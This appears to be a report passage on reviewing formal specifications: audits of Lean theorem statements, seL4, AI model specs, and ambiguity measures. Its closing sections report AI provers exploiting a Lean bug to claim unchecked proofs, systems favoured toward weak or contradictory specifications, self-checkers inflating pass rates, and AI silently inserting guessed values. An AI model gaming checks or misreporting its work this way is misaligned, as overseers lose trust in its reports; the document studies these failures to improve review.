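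A one-line specification that leaves judgments of harm to a committee covers cases that nobody foresaw. The committee can revise its judgments as ideas of harm change, and it can choose a default for each case instead of fixing one for all of them.

This moves the normative content into the committee's answers without reducing it, though. People who accept the line are accepting answers they haven't seen, so they need some reason to trust the committee. Expertise alone may not be enough, since Kim and colleagues (2021) cite research that found professional ethicists' moral intuitions to be as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

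An idealised process also makes the proof harder. To prove that a robot does what people *would* agree on, engineers need a world model that predicts their agreement, and nobody knows how to build one. There may also be nothing to predict, since after years of discussion people might still disagree, or might endorse all four of the principles about worlds A to D.

A real committee is easier to handle because the robot can ask it. "The robot never acts in a disputed case without the committee's approval" is a descriptive statement, and engineers could prove it with fairly modest assumptions about the hardware. The moral questions are then who sits on the committee, whether a majority is enough, which cases count as disputed, and what the robot does for a patient in severe pain at night while it waits for an answer. Those questions would fit on a page and are similar to the ones people settle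 when they write a constitution. Voters who elect a parliament also accept laws they haven't seen, but they can vote the parliament out, so the hospital's page would need to specify how patients and staff could replace the committee.

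## Can people check that a specification says what they mean?

The hospital's page, whether it lists limits or names a committee, protects patients only if somebody notices when it is wrong. Miranda is hopeful about this because a reviewer needs to keep in mind only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not every line of a machine-made proof. That is much less to read, but people can still misread it. The best evidence of how often they do comes from mathematics, because mathematicians usually know what a statement is supposed to mean.

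### Fifty theorems

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean. They wrote only the statements, by hand, over ten months, and mostly chose easy ones. They then reviewed every translation in depth for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper. After this review, they asked AI models to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

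Experts who had the original and could write to its authors still got about a fifth of the statements wrong. The audit seems to have worked, because nobody has found another error since the release. By 2 October 2026, people had submitted machine-written proofs of 40 of the corrected statements.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40 per cent of the original formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems.

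### A sequence that repeats after zero steps

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five such collections, including miniF2F. One of their examples is a problem about a sequence W that repeats every N steps, where N is the smallest positive number for which this is true. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" like this:

*For every N′ less than N, W does not repeat every N′ steps.*

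This looks right, but N′ can be zero, and any sequence matches itself after a shift of zero steps, so no sequence meets the condition. The theorem's assumptions therefore contradict each other and entail any conclusion. Adding "and greater than zero" fixes the condition.

Lean's arithmetic can mislead readers in a similar way. In the natural numbers, which start at zero, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose an engineer writes the painkiller robot's four-hour rule as "the number of hours since the last dose, minus 4, is at least 0". With natural numbers, this formula is true even one minute after a dose. A nurse who read it as ordinary arithmetic would approve it.

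Software can flag many of these traps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong. But such checks can't establish whether a statement means what its author intended.

### How well do models catch the errors?

Language models can compare a formal statement with the English one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems whose errors they already knew. GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. The model could still help a reviewer who has time to check each warning.

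*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with harder material. It contains 197 statements from 18 current Lean projects, and 110 of the statements do not match their English originals. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83 per cent of the 197 correctly. It caught 81 per cent of the mismatches, and 88 per cent of the statements it flagged were mismatches. With a more detailed prompt, it caught 93 per cent of the mismatches, but only 72 per cent of the statements it flagged were mismatches.

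Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain, so the scores partly measure agreement between two OpenAI models. The researchers also searched the projects' histories for likely mistakes, so the high share of mismatches isn't an error rate for Lean projects.

The more important lesson for a safety proof is that the task is hard because a short statement can depend on many definitions in other files. To interpret a typical statement in the collection, a reviewer needs about ten of the project's own definitions and theorems, including the statement itself, and for each of two others, over 4,700. One theorem about random steps assumed that the size of each step was known beforehand and that its expected value, given what was known, was zero. Together these assumptions imply that every step is zero, so the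 theorem covered only a process that never moves. Someone who read the main statement without looking up the definitions would have missed this.

### The seL4 kernel

Software specifications are usually longer than mathematical theorems. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof in Isabelle that the code of seL4, a small kernel, does what its specification says. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory and controls what each program can do.

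| Part | Approximate length in lines |
|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 |
| C code | 8,700 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

The proof is about forty times as long as the specification, so people who trust Isabelle can skip most of the reading. But the specification is more than half as long as the code, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the project's specifications needed extensive revision to match the intended behaviour.

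The specification leaves out how long operations take, so a program might still learn a secret by timing them. The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly worked correctly. For some processors, later work removed the assumption about the compiler.

Researchers also proved that the specification has consequences that are easier to judge, such as that a program can't change data without permission. Proving such consequences is a good way to help people review a long specification, because a hospital manager who can't read 4,900 lines of Isabelle can still say whether she wants that property. If the permissions were set correctly, the property would stop the ward's entertainment system from altering a patient's dose, but it wouldn't show that the dose was right.

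### Eighty-four pages of principles

The most detailed published norms for AI systems are in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It is 84 pages long, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues). Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and describes it as "optimized for precision over accessibility". This is a reasonable choice for training, but it makes public review harder.

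OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework". The document is in English, so "formal" here means official. OpenAI also keeps revising it. An update on 18 August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed some outdated guidance. Someone who approved the earlier version would have to read the changes and consider how they affect the rest.

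A shorter text might not be clearer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the US Constitution is only four pages long, yet people have used "oceans of ink" to interpret it. It also suggests that a very general principle, such as doing what is good for humanity, may be harder to understand than a specific one.

### Putting the principles under stress

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in that year's version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They had AI models write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models then answered the requests. The researchers expected the Spec to be unclear where OpenAI's models, all trained to follow it, gave very different answers.

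Three AI judges then read the whole Spec and decided whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1 per cent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

Some of these cases were contradictions. For example, a user may ask for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Giving it breaks the Spec's safety rules, while refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". Principles that sometimes conflict aren't necessarily a mistake, since W. D. Ross thought that moral duties often conflict. But the text then has to specify which one takes priority, or leave the choice to the model.

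The judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, the model wrote a home-school science curriculum for a parent who wanted to leave out evolution and climate change but still prepare the children for college. A judge based on OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but one based on Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a breach of the rules on factual accuracy because it left out well-established theories.

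The study is weaker evidence about the Spec than it appears. The requests were deliberately difficult, and no people served as judges. When all five models fail, the models may also be at fault. For example, all of them refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec they were supposed to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see this as a tension within the Spec, but the models may have failed to follow a fairly clear instruction.

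### The same words, different verdicts

Reviewers may approve a rule together and find out only later that they read it differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose to measure this by asking people how a rule applies to particular cases. If x is the average share of readers who judge that the rule permits a case, the disagreement about that case is:

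*d = 4x(1 − x)*

Suppose 30 nurses judge whether the rule "relieve severe pain promptly" permits a robot to make a patient wait fifteen minutes. If all of them think it does, their disagreement, d, is 0. If 27 think so, d is 0.36, and if they split evenly, d is 1. The rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 possible university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies. A politically balanced group of 30 Americans judged each policy. The researchers also had a language model play readers with different backgrounds. The model's ranking of the policies by ambiguity correlated with the human ranking at 0.48, which is only moderate but much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was.

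In a second test, the researchers constructed policies whose wording was a poor guide to whether readers would agree on cases. The direct ratings put these policies in almost the reverse of the right order. The researchers used simulated readers and designed the test to make direct ratings fail, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. But it suggests that reviewers shouldn't rely on whether a rule sounds clear.

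People who agree on what each principle implies may still combine the principles differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes applying one list of principles in several ways, such as having a language model weigh them together or counting how many principles favour each of two answers. Dong and colleagues report that different methods chose the same answer only 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They stress that none of the methods need be wrong. The list doesn't settle how to combine its principles, which is a further normative choice.

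### No original to compare with

When Browning and colleagues couldn't tell what a theorem meant, they asked the mathematicians who had proved it. A hospital can ask the committee that wrote "relieve severe pain promptly", but the committee members may have had different cases in mind, or may not have considered anything as specific as a fifteen-minute wait. The reviewers then have no settled meaning to compare the formula with, so they have to decide what the rule should be, and the people who approved the original wording may not like the result.

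Mathematics has a milder version of this problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents 7,559 statements in Lean, describes how attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems led people to add several hypotheses to the English version. But once somebody points out a trivial exception, mathematicians can usually agree that the problem wasn't meant to include it, whereas two nurses can still disagree about the fifteen minutes even when they fully understand the rule, the patient and each other.

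Dong and colleagues looked at whether vague wording helps opposing groups agree in four online public consultations, using simulated readers to measure ambiguity. More ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across the groups. In a separate experiment on political questions, ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" responses without winning over many opponents. These are only correlations, but they give a committee little reason to write vague rules in the hope that people will agree now and argue about details later.

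### Better ways to review

Besides reading a specification, reviewers can work out what it implies in cases where they already know what they want, which is probably the most useful check. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts about definitions, which contributors use to check that the definitions behave as expected. The hospital could require a proof that a robot with a jammed hatch *fails* its specification. A similar test would have exposed the mistakes in Li's definition of alignment, which an AI could meet by being indifferent to human extinction.

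A second method is to search the specification for results its writers didn't intend. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and people inspect the results. A surprisingly easy proof of a hard conjecture often means that somebody has formalised it wrongly. For the hospital, software could search for robots that satisfy every rule, and the staff could look for any they would never allow on the ward. Neither method will reveal harms that the world model can't express, such as harm to patients the model leaves out.

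Independent teams can also formalise the same text and compare the results. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. For 91 olympiad problems, they tried to prove the system's statements equivalent to ones that people had already written, and succeeded for 70. The comparison also showed that 8 of the human versions were defective or unfinished and that one of the system's was wrong. Most of the rest remained unresolved.

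With norms, this method often reveals disagreements that no proof can settle, as it did when three coders translated Australian copyright law. These disagreements would still make a useful agenda for a committee, because somebody has to decide each one.

AI models can help find unclear passages in long documents. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which models from different companies apply a text to real conversations. When the models disagree, software traces the disagreement to a section and drafts a change for a person to review. The models come from different companies because related models share biases and may agree even when the text is unclear.

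*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests reducing such disagreement in two ways borrowed from law, by rewriting the rule or by restricting how readers may interpret it, as courts do with canons of interpretation. Both can make verdicts more predictable, but a rule that everyone applies the same way can still be bad. If the restrictions decide hard cases, people need to review them as well as the rule.

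### When an AI writes the specification

AI systems increasingly write formal statements as well as proofs. Most recent contributions to *Formal Conjectures* involve AI tools, and reviewers use language models to check them, although a person must still approve each one. The danger is greater if one system writes a safety specification and then proves that it or another system complies, because any misunderstanding may appear in both the specification and the proof, and Lean will not detect it.

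The system may also have an incentive to write a weak specification. If developers reward it for finished proofs, contradictory assumptions like those in the sequence problem make its task trivial. Training can favour such shortcuts even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug.

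Asking the system to check its own specification may not help much. Hirtz and colleagues' system has a built-in AI checker that criticises each draft translation, and the system revises the draft until the checker accepts it. They compared the checker's verdicts with a separate AI judge's on 300 competition problems, giving the system a written solution to each. The table shows how many translations compiled in Lean and passed as faithful.

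| Feedback during revision | Passed the built-in checker | Passed the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's error messages only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Error messages and the built-in checker | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The built-in checker's figure rose by 19 points, while the separate judge's rose by about 2. The separate judge is strict and may reject some good translations, so the real improvement could be larger than 2 points. But a hospital that saw only the built-in checker's figure would probably be far too confident. When three Lean experts judged 45 especially difficult drafts, the built-in checker's verdicts matched theirs 71 per cent of the time.

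Another of their findings matters even more for norms. Many competition problems ask for a number, which a translator who hasn't seen the solution shouldn't supply. A version of the system that translated each problem in one step put a guessed answer into 71 per cent of its statements, and about half of the guesses the researchers checked were wrong. A simpler version that was told not to solve the problems still put guesses into 63 per cent. Splitting the translation into stages reduced the figure to under 3 per cent, mainly because the system wrote "there is a number such that …" instead of guessing.

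A hospital's policy might leave open how long a patient in severe pain may wait. An AI that formalises the policy could fill in "thirty minutes" without telling anyone. In mathematics, a wrong guess in formalising a statement usually makes it impossible to prove, which warns reviewers. But it might be easy to prove that a system meets the thirty-minute limit, and the proof would not show that the AI had chosen the limit instead of the hospital.

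The best protection is probably for people to settle the statement before the prover starts. When OpenAI's models worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Lean proof used a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. The dispute over whether the Lean proof matched the prose proof therefore didn't affect what the Lean proof established. Anthropic's proofs about software libraries had a similar safeguard, since their specifications came from existing tests.

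A hospital won't usually find a suitable specification already written. But before any AI drafts the formulas, its staff could agree on a set of cases and the verdict they want in each. They could withhold some of the cases from the system and use them to test what it writes. If the formulas give a different verdict on a withheld case, the staff will have to decide whether to revise the formulas or their own verdict.
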